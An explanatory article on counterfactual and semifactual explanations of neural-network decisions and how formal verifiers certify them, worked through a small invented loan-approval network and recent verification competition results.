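# Counterfactual and semifactual explanations of neural network decisions, certified by formal verification

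## Counterfactual and semifactual explanations, and why one point is not enough

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "if your income had been higher by this much, the bank would have approved the loan." A semifactual explanation describes a change that would have left the decision the same, such as "even if your income had been higher by this much, the bank would still have refused." Both belong to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who run them or are affected by their decisions. Formal verification is a separate field that uses programs to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. Researchers have begun to combine the two fields because an ordinary counterfactual or semifactual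 explanation relies on a single altered input, which is a weak basis for an explanation.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network, the features pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum z. The most common is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives each class a raw score, or logit, and the network chooses the class with the highest logit. With two classes, it can instead compare a single score with a threshold. Training sets the weights and biases, but in a network of useful size nobody can tell from them why the network made a particular decision.

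The loan network is an invented example with two features, income x1 and debt x2, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two neurons and one score:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), s = h1 − h2 − 0.5

The network approves when s > 0 and otherwise refuses. Take an applicant with income 0.30 and debt 0.40. The first neuron gives h1 = max(0, 0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20, and the second gives h2 = max(0, −0.30) = 0. The score is 0.20 − 0 − 0.50 = −0.30, so the network refuses. The second neuron affects the score only when income and debt add up to more than 1. At (0.80, 0.70), h1 is 0.90 and h2 is 0.50, so s = −0.10, and the network refuses an applicant it would approve without the second neuron.

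### "If only"

The proposal to explain algorithmic decisions this way goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wrote during a dispute over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation. They argued that an explanation can be useful without exposing the model's workings if it tells a person which outside facts the decision depended on. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused them a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have offered it on £45,000. Such a statement might help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

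The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis himself thought the notion of closeness between worlds was the theory's weak spot. The same weakness appears in machine learning as the problem of choosing a distance function.

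Write M for the classifier, x for the original input and d for a distance. The standard definition is then an optimisation problem:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x)

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report that this basic form remains popular in practice. Most methods only approximate the minimum. Wachter and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and minimised λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the network's score and y′ is the score they wanted. They raised λ step by step until the score was close enough to its target. Because methods rarely find the exact minimum, it is convenient to call any altered input that the network decides differently a "counterfactual explanation", and to count closer ones as better. For the refused applicant, raising income to 0.46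 with debt unchanged gives s = 0.92 − 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.02, so (0.46, 0.40) is a counterfactual explanation.

### "Even if"

Philosophers were writing about counterfactual conditionals in the 1940s, and the later debate over "even if" sentences was mostly about when they are true. Psychologists studied how such sentences affect listeners. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, describe 2002 experiments by McCloy and Byrne that used stories such as one in which Philip has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People blame the choice of dessert more when told that another dessert would have spared him, and less when told that the banana split would have made him just as ill. The survey traces the first use of "even if" explanations in AI to Doyle and colleagues in 2004, who justified a decision by pointing to a more extreme case with the same outcome. For example, a patient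 with a moderate temperature can go home because an earlier patient with a much higher one did.

According to *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), a good counterfactual makes the smallest change that flips the outcome, often across several features, while a good semifactual makes the largest change that does not flip it, ideally in one feature. For example, if a bank refuses a $70,000 loan and adds that it would also have refused $10,000, the applicant learns that the amount was probably not the main obstacle, and wonders what was.

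No formal definition of a semifactual has won general acceptance. Artelt and colleagues list several. One asks for the largest change that keeps the decision. Another asks for a sparse change that takes the input no farther from the point where the decision would flip. A third asks for the smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take. What they share is easy to state. For a set R of allowed alterations,

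M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in R

and the single altered input is the special case in which R has one member. With debt fixed at 0.40, raising the applicant's income to 0.40 gives s = 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10: even if income rose to 0.40, the network would refuse. Here one can do better than a single point, because the score climbs steadily from −0.30 to −0.10 along the way, so the refusal stands at every income in between. In a larger network the score may rise and fall between two points, and checking the endpoint says nothing about the middle.

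Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that "if only" explanations show how fragile a network's decision is, while "even if" explanations show how resilient it is.

### What makes an explanation a good one

Researchers usually judge a counterfactual by five criteria. It should be valid (the network decides the altered input differently), close to the original, sparse (few features change), plausible (it resembles real data) and actionable (it changes only what the person can change). *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods, measures validity as the share of people for whom a method finds a working counterfactual, closeness as average straight-line distance, sparsity as the average number of changed features, and plausibility as average distance to the nearest training examples. For actionability,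 its test on census income data holds sex and age fixed. The paper describes these criteria as inherently in tension.

Closeness alone already admits several answers. For the refused applicant, three ordinary ways of measuring distance pick out three different points where the score reaches zero:

| What the distance counts | Nearest point with s = 0 | Change from (0.30, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | (0.45, 0.40) | income +0.15 |
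| Straight-line distance | (0.42, 0.34) | income +0.12, debt −0.06 |
| Largest single change | (0.40, 0.30) | income +0.10, debt −0.10 |

The first measure gives the sparse answer, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues recommended it. They recommended dividing each feature's change by a measure of that feature's spread in the data. The mathematics does not determine which row is best, since an applicant who finds it easier to pay off a little debt than to get a large raise would prefer another row.

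Some counterfactuals are clearly implausible. *NICE* (2021), a paper on counterfactual search, gives the example of advice to wait until the age of 140. Wachter and colleagues found similar problems with a network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distance, their search assigned fractional and negative values to race, which can only be 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search moved one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread brought the averages back to believable values. The plain-distance search with restricted race values also changed every black student's race to white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race, so an explanation that isn't actionable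 can still help someone investigating the model.

### Why the closest counterfactual sits on the edge

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision flips, which in the loan network are the inputs where s crosses zero. Searching for the closest counterfactual leads to that boundary. Suppose an approved input has a positive score. Because the score changes continuously, a point slightly nearer to the applicant also has a positive score, so the first input was not the closest. The same argument applies to each nearer point until no margin remains. In the loan network, an income of 0.45 gives exactly s = 0, which is a refusal, while 0.4501 gets approval. Strictly speaking, there is no closest counterfactual, and a program returns a point slightly past the boundary.

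*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise for the penalty method. If the score is linear with weights w and is m below its target, the method with a suitable λ changes the input by (m / ‖w‖²)·w. Near the applicant, the loan network is linear, with s = 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5. So w = (2, −1), ‖w‖² = 5, m = 0.30, and the change is 0.06·(2, −1) = (0.12, −0.06). The new input is (0.42, 0.34), the middle row of the table.

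DeepFool, a well-known algorithm for attacking image classifiers, takes the same step and reaches the same point. It produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets them wrong, such as a turtle that a network labels a rifle. Wachter and colleagues had already called DeepFool's output "a counterfactual by a different name", though they noted that such attacks spread tiny changes over many features and tend to produce unrealistic images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, went further and called counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They argued that the difference lies in what the features mean to people, so an explanation can mention "income" but not the brightness of one pixel.

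Freiesleben's argument is the stronger one. A classifier that is never wrong still has counterfactuals (which small change would turn this 3 into a 9?), but it has no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example has to be a mistake. In the loan example, an attack would be an applicant getting the money by claiming two more pets than they own. Freiesleben also notes a smaller difference. An attack still works somewhat farther from the original input, whereas a counterfactual that is not the closest one may include changes that played no part in the decision. Whether (0.42, 0.34) is sound advice or an exploitable error depends on whether a person with those finances ought to get a loan, so no calculation on the network alone can tell counterfactuals from adversarial examples.

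### What an explanation may need to withstand

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of 0.46 would have been enough. A year later the applicant returns with income 0.41 and debt 0.45, each within 0.05 of the target. Now h1 = 0.82 − 0.45 = 0.37, h2 is still 0, and s = −0.13, so the network refuses again. The explanation was true, but it covered only one point. Even an income of 0.45 with debt at exactly 0.40 would have been refused. A semifactual at the edge is no more robust. "Even if your income rose to 0.45" holds at debt 0.40, but at debt 0.39 the score is 0.01 and the network approves.

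Inexact execution of this kind is the first change an explanation may need to be robust to. Leofante and Lomuscio (2023), in *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems*, define robustness the same way for both types of explanation. An explanation x′ is robust up to δ if the network gives the same decision at every input that differs from x′ by at most δ in each feature. In their tests on credit data, explanations from a popular search method were robust for small δ, but most failed for larger δ. Overshooting can be as dangerous as falling short. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, describe a hypothetical applicant who is told to earn £55,000, but the model then refuses them at £55,100.

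For the loan applicant, an income of 0.53 is a safer target than 0.46, though it requires a larger raise. If income then falls short by 0.05 and debt overshoots by 0.05, the score is 0.96 − 0.45 − 0.50 = 0.01, still an approval. Jiang and colleagues find that the literature often treats the need for a larger change as unavoidable, though in neural networks some robust methods have found counterfactuals that require smaller changes than those found by methods that ignore robustness. Testing individual points cannot, in general, show that every point in the region around the target is approved, because there are infinitely many. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim about all of them at once.

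A region can also be defined by fixing some features and letting the others vary, rather than as a small box around a point. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines explanations in which some features take new values, some must keep their old ones, and the rest may vary freely without undoing the new decision. Suppose a rule approves anyone who has both A and B, or who has C, and an applicant has only A. Gaining C guarantees approval whatever the other features are, but gaining B guarantees it only if the applicant keeps A. A single altered input would not show this difference. In the paper's experiments on tree ensembles and neural networks, these guaranteed explanations generally needed no more feature changes than those from popular single-point methods.

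Explanations should also be consistent, so that similar people get similar ones, but a small change in the original input can change the explanation substantially. Suppose the bank changes only one feature and picks whichever change is smaller. An applicant at (0.44, 0.55) is told that income should rise to just over 0.60, while an applicant with nearly the same features, at (0.45, 0.56), is told that debt should fall to just under 0.40. Both statements are valid, but the second applicant may fairly ask why the advice is so different.

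Finally, the network may change while the applicant is saving. Banks retrain their models, and if retraining shifts the constant in the loan network's score from −0.50 to −0.53, the input (0.46, 0.40) scores −0.01 and the applicant is refused despite the promised approval. A related problem is model multiplicity, where several networks are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, so a counterfactual for one fails on another. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a fourth category. Protection against one of these problems does not guarantee protection against another. They cite work showing that, even for linear models, robustness to inexact execution and robustness to model changes are generally independent.

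## How a verifier proves a claim about a whole region of inputs

Suppose the bank wants to promise approval to anyone whose income and debt are each within 0.05 of the safer target, (0.53, 0.40). The bank can query a verifier to find out whether the network would approve every such applicant.

### Queries and their answers

A query to a verifier consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. Here the network is the loan network, and the region pairs every income from 0.48 to 0.58 with every debt from 0.35 to 0.45 (δ = 0.05). The property is approval, s > 0.

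With more than two classes, the property to prove is usually that the chosen class's logit stays above all the others. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reduce this to one number, the smallest gap anywhere in the region between the chosen class's logit and the largest of the other logits. A verifier rarely computes this number exactly, but it can compute a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the network's decision is the same throughout the region.

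The verifier can return one of three answers. "Proved" means that every input in the region has the property. A counterexample is a specific input in the region that lacks it, which anyone can check by running the network once. "Undecided" usually means that the time limit ran out, and it is not evidence against the claim. The query in many tools is whether an input that lacks the property exists, so they return "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample.

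A "proved" answer, together with the network, region and property it applies to, is a certificate. If the claim is "the network refuses everyone in this region", a counterexample is an input in the region that the network approves, so it is also a counterfactual explanation.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to attempt a proof is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each neuron gets a lowest and a highest possible value, calculated from the ranges in the layer before it. For the loan query, the sums inside the two neurons have these ranges:

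z1 = 2·x1 − x2 runs from 2·0.48 − 0.45 = 0.51 to 2·0.58 − 0.35 = 0.81

z2 = x1 + x2 − 1 runs from 0.48 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.17 to 0.58 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.03

The first sum is always positive, so h1 has the same range, 0.51 to 0.81. The second can take either sign, which makes that neuron unstable on this region, and h2 runs from 0 to 0.03. The lowest score these ranges allow is

s ≥ 0.51 − 0.03 − 0.5 = −0.02

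The property requires s > 0, so a lower bound of −0.02 leaves the query undecided. There may be no input that scores −0.02, because the calculation combined the lowest h1, which occurs at an income of 0.48, with the highest h2, which occurs at an income of 0.58, and no applicant has both incomes. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two neurons sharing an input.

Interval bounds can be exact. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a toy network whose weights are all positive, so every neuron reaches its minimum at the same input. With two inputs fixed and the third free to vary between 0 and 1, one class's logit stays between 46 and 55 and the other's between 15 and 22, which proves that the network predicts the first class throughout that range. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights over many layers, and their bounds tend to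 get looser with each layer.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method stores a formula in the inputs for each neuron. This is simple for a stable neuron. Throughout the region h1 equals 2·x1 − x2, and a neuron whose sum is never positive equals 0. An unstable neuron has a bent graph, which no single line matches, but two lines can enclose it. If z runs from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

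The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the bend. For h2, with l = −0.17 and u = 0.03, the upper line is 0.15·(z2 + 0.17). The score subtracts h2, so the upper line gives the lower bound on the score:

s ≥ (2·x1 − x2) − 0.15·(x1 + x2 − 0.83) − 0.5 = 1.85·x1 − 1.15·x2 − 0.3755

This expression has a minimum of −0.005, at income 0.48 and debt 0.45. That improves on −0.02 because income now appears only once and so cannot take two values at the same time, but it is still too low to prove the claim.

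CROWN, a method from 2018, does the same for deep networks. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several later refinements, α,β-CROWN, which won this annual contest. Its α part adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to find the best bound. In the loan query it would have nothing to adjust, because the bound doesn't use the lower line of h2. Other verifiers, such as PyRAT and CORA, enclose the possible values in geometric shapes called zonotopes.

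### Branch and bound

The remaining slack in the loan query comes from a single unstable neuron, so the verifier can consider its two cases separately.

If h2 is inactive (z2 ≤ 0), then h2 = 0 and s = 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5 ≥ 0.96 − 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.01.

If h2 is active (z2 ≥ 0), it equals x1 + x2 − 1, and s = x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.48 − 0.90 + 0.5 = 0.08.

Every input in the region falls under at least one of the two cases, and the score is positive in both. This proves that the network approves every applicant within 0.05 of (0.53, 0.40).

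The second bound is conservative, but good enough here. It uses an income of 0.48 and a debt of 0.45, which add up to 0.93, so h2 is inactive there. Among inputs where h2 is active, the lowest score is 0.15. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including case conditions, such as h2 being active, in the linear bounds.

Larger networks require repeating the same step many times. De Palma and colleagues describe the general procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, starting with the whole query. It searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it takes a subproblem off the list and computes a lower bound. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished; if not, the verifier splits it in two and adds both halves to the list. The claim is proved when the list is empty.

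A verifier can split the range of an input instead of splitting on a neuron, and the choice matters a great deal. In the loan query, though, splitting the income range at 0.53 works just as well, even with interval bounds. For incomes from 0.48 to 0.53, the second neuron is always inactive and s ≥ 0.01. For incomes from 0.53 to 0.58, the first neuron is at least 0.61 and s ≥ 0.08.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example where splitting the range of one input at a time fails. Their network computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, as max(0, x) + max(0, y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but interval bounds give a maximum of 2 and linear bounds give 1.5. If the verifier keeps halving the range of x, the bound near x = 1 approaches 1 but never reaches it, because y − x can still take either sign. One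 split on the sign of y − x completes the proof, because the output is y when y − x is positive and x otherwise. Their tool makes such diagonal cuts in the input space. On a standard set of aircraft networks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than an established tool that only cuts one input at a time.

### The exact encoding

It is also possible to write the whole query as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and hand it to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable ReLU h = max(0, z), with z between l and u, gets a switch a that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

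h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The second and fourth constraints force h = z when a = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when a = 0, so the constraints describe the neuron exactly. The solver then minimises s over the region. For the loan query the minimum is 0.01, at income 0.48 and debt 0.45, so this method gives the worst input as well as the proof.

If the switch may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints combine into h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from the linear bounds. The minimum then drops back to −0.005. Solvers typically start with this relaxed problem and branch on the switches, so the exact encoding is closely related to the previous method. The encoding also needs values for l and u, and tighter values reduce the solver's work. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes l and u with its own linear bounds and passes the program to a commercial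 solver.

### What sampling misses

Testing random points from the region, instead of using a verifier, can miss inputs that the network refuses. Suppose the bank had offered an income target of 0.52 instead of 0.53. The region would then include the point (0.47, 0.45), where s = 0.94 − 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.01 and the network refuses. The refused inputs form a triangle in that corner, covering 1/400 of the region. A hundred random samples would all miss the triangle about 78% of the time, while a verifier would return the corner as a counterexample.

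Checking the corners would have been enough in this example, but only because of the shape of this score. In general, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region. The number of corners also doubles with each feature that varies, so a region in which 30 features vary has more than a billion corners.

SobolBox, one of the contest's entrants, samples inputs, improves the most extreme outputs by local search, and reports "proved" if the range of outputs it has found satisfies the claim. That range can be too narrow, because the search may miss more extreme outputs. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, under the stricter of two scoring rules, the organisers of the 2025 contest counted 55 of SobolBox's results as incorrect or missing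 a valid counterexample, and none of α,β-CROWN's.

Searching for bad inputs is still useful, and verifiers routinely do it before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, follows the network's gradient downhill to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple competing on 17 benchmarks rather than 24. On the aircraft networks, which both tools attempted, it completed 54 of the 139 proofs. Counterexamples often take little computation to find, and most of the effort in verification goes into the proofs.

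### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. They left the loan query undecided, and running them for longer would not have helped. SobolBox is unsound because it sometimes treats a failure to find a counterexample as proof that none exists.

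Branch and bound on neurons is complete for ReLU networks. There are only finitely many ways to fix the states of the unstable neurons, and once they are all fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can decide the case exactly. Some splitting methods lack this guarantee. Hjort and Rezine prove that their procedure is sound as long as the bounds and cuts it uses are sound, but note that it may never terminate.

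For explanations, soundness matters more than completeness. An unsound verifier may lead the bank to promise an approval that the network later denies, whereas an incomplete one leaves some true promises unproved. Even when the algorithm is sound, rounding errors or bugs in the program can make its results wrong. De Palma and colleagues point out that verifiers need time limits to cope with large networks, so even complete verifiers often return "undecided".

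### Why the problem is hard

One unstable neuron creates two cases, two neurons create four, and 30 create more than a billion. Bounds usually eliminate most of these cases early, but no known method does so for every network, and there is good reason to expect that none exists.

The reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. The best-known is satisfiability: given a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", is there a way to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds? Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

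max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives a total of zero exactly when the whole list holds. The inputs can also take fractional values, so the network needs a second output to detect them. The function max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) does this, since between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. If a complete verifier can determine whether any input makes both totals zero, it has solved the puzzle.

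Satisfiability is NP-complete, so verification is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers believe none exists. Bassan and colleagues credit the NP-hardness result for neural networks to Katz and colleagues in 2017 and to Sälzer and Lange in 2021. The contest's SAT ReLU benchmark uses the construction to convert 100 random puzzles with known answers into networks, so the organisers can check whether verifiers get them right.

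A worst-case result is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. The number of neurons that are unstable on the region tends to matter more, and this depends partly on how the network is written. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

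### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 contest gave each tool 3,373 queries in its main track, on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. In second place, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The overall percentage is not a forecast for any given network, because the participating teams proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include. The individual results from Ladner and colleagues are more informative:

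| Benchmark | Network type | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| cGAN (generated road images) | convolutional, some with transformer parts | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
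| CORA (small images) | fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | convolutional with skip connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The first row shows how much faster verifiers have become. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of just under two minutes per query. These networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, which is close to the size a simple credit-scoring network might be, so certificates for such models are realistic.

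A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The cGAN networks are by far the largest in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, and within small ranges. In the smaller CIFAR-100 networks, all 3,072 inputs vary at once. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's creators also made it harder by removing the queries that plain CROWN could already prove. The contest's networks go up to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the queries on it change only a single pixel.

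An explanation may also require many queries. De Palma and colleagues report that the most demanding kind of feature-based explanation has been difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear neurons. They obtained useful explanations for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs by reusing work between queries and allowing some features to remain undecided.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

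Some networks are easier to verify because their developers trained them for it. In certified training, the training program computes bounds for a small region around each example and penalises the network for the worst outcome that the bounds allow. This pushes the network towards decisions that are stable in those regions, and towards weights for which quickly computed bounds are tight. An ordinary network may have counterexamples close to most inputs, or be stable in ways that a verifier cannot prove in the available time.

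Even with such training, proofs can be slow and accuracy suffers. A 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers produced by recent certified training. For each one, its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Three of the six illustrate the trade-offs (certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the decision):

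| Classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Classifiers trained without regard to verification get well over 90% of these images right. The first two rows also show how much the verifier's limits can affect the result. The wider network is more accurate than the narrower one but has a lower certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on more than enough of the wider network's images to account for the difference, so that network may be just as robust, but with less of its robustness proved. For the contest, the benchmark's creator selected 60 queries across the range of difficulty, including some that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

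### The distance to language models

Large language models are transformers, and the contest includes a benchmark of pure transformers. These are image classifiers with two or three layers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60%. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The largest language models have at least hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many.

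Besides their size, transformers are hard to verify because they multiply computed values by one another and pass them through smooth functions such as softmax, so fixing the state of every ReLU no longer makes the network linear. A verifier can still split ranges into smaller and smaller pieces, but the argument that only finitely many exact cases remain no longer applies. For text, it is also unclear what the region should be, because text is discrete and most points in a box around a sentence's numerical representation don't correspond to any sentence.

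Existing work on text mostly avoids these problems by verifying something smaller. In the contest's safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks the classifier on a box that contains the original sentence and a set of generated paraphrases. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. In 2026, the NeuralSAT team, another contest entrant, published a first step towards verifying large GPT models. For now, complete verification with a definite answer is realistic for small and medium-sized networks, especially when few inputs vary, but not for current language models.

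## Finding a counterfactual and certifying the region around it

The proof about the loan network took the target, (0.53, 0.40), and the radius, 0.05, as given. A bank with thousands of refused applicants would want a program that finds a target for each applicant and computes how far the network's approval extends around it. Leofante and Lomuscio built such a program on top of existing verifiers. Other researchers search for the nearest target around which the network approves every point within a required distance. This search takes more computation.

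### Noisy execution

Leofante and Lomuscio use the term noisy execution for the problem of people following advice only approximately. With M for the network, x for the original input and x′ for the counterfactual explanation, their condition for robustness up to δ is

M(x″) = M(x′) for every x″ with |x″ᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ in every feature i

The inputs x″ fill a box centred on the explanation. The condition does not limit the distance from x to x′, so a robust explanation can still require large changes from the applicant.

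Leofante and Lomuscio state that deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance of the applicant is NP-complete, and that deciding whether a particular counterfactual is robust up to δ is coNP-complete.

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For the existence question, the counterfactual itself is the proof, because checking it only requires running the network on it once and measuring its distance from the original input. The question is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. Leofante (2023), in *Robust Explainable AI*, derives its hardness from that of local robustness, the property that a network gives the same decision throughout a box around some input. Any counterexample to local robustness is a counterfactual, so a fast way to tell whether counterfactuals exist would also settle every local robustness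 query quickly.

In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof. Here, one refused input inside the box is enough to show that an approval is not robust. Nobody knows a comparably short proof of "yes" that works for all networks, so a verifier has to use bounds and case splits, as it did for the box around (0.53, 0.40).

### Two procedures

The simpler procedure checks an explanation that another method produced. The user supplies the network, the explanation and a radius, and the program runs a verifier to check whether the decision stays the same throughout the box. For the loan target (0.46, 0.40) with δ = 0.01, the verifier would return a counterexample such as (0.45, 0.41), where s = 0.90 − 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.01.

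The other procedure produces the explanation as well:

1. Ask the verifier to prove that the network refuses everyone in the region of acceptable targets. If it succeeds, that region contains no counterfactual, and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample as the explanation.
3. Find the largest δ up to which the explanation is robust, by bisection.

Bisection works here because an explanation that is robust up to some radius is also robust up to every smaller one. The program keeps two numbers, a radius it has proved and a radius at which it has found a counterexample, and tests the midpoint. For (0.53, 0.40), with 0.10 as the first radius to try, the queries run as follows:

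| Radius tested | Lowest score in the box | Answer | Largest robust radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.14 | counterexample | 0 and 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | proved | 0.05 and 0.10 |
| 0.075 | −0.065 | counterexample | 0.05 and 0.075 |
| 0.0625 | −0.0275 | counterexample | 0.05 and 0.0625 |
| 0.05625 | −0.00875 | counterexample | 0.05 and 0.05625 |
| 0.053125 | 0.000625 | proved | 0.053125 and 0.05625 |

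Ten more queries would narrow the gap about a thousandfold. The exact limit is 0.16/3, or about 0.0533. The worst deviation lowers income by δ and raises debt by δ. While the second neuron is inactive, the income change lowers the score by 2δ and the debt change lowers it by δ; while the neuron is active, these amounts are δ and 2δ. The score falls by 3δ in both cases, so in this network the radius around any approved input is its score divided by three. For (0.46, 0.40), that gives 0.02/3, or about 0.0067. Larger networks have no such formula, so the program has to query a verifier.

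Leofante and Lomuscio say that any complete verifier works, and they used Venus and VeriNet unmodified. If the verifier is incomplete or runs out of time, the program has to treat "undecided" as a failure. The radius it reports is still valid but may be too small. For example, plain interval bounds would certify a radius of only about 0.046 for the target (0.53, 0.40).

### Results on credit data

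Leofante and Lomuscio tested both procedures on HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit lines that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a public challenge on explainable machine learning. They checked explanations from the Contrastive Explanation Method, a popular gradient search that produces both counterfactuals and semifactuals. Most of these explanations failed at larger radii, which is unsurprising because the method's designers did not aim for robustness. But without a check of this kind, users cannot tell a fragile explanation from a robust one.

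Explanations from Leofante and Lomuscio's own procedure also had small radii on average, because the first query returns whichever counterexample the verifier happens to reach, and the bisection measures the radius around that point without moving it. They suggest that users and regulators keep only the explanations with large radii. That helps an auditor with many explanations more than an applicant who has received only one. Their conference summary describes the radii only in words, so readers can't tell from it whether a typical certificate would cover the deviations of a real applicant.

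In a further experiment, they allowed changes only to features that a person can change, such as education but not ethnicity. Since the search is a verifier query, this only requires fixing the other features in the region. The procedure still found counterfactuals with certified radii. (Their other case study, on traffic signs, concerns semifactuals.)

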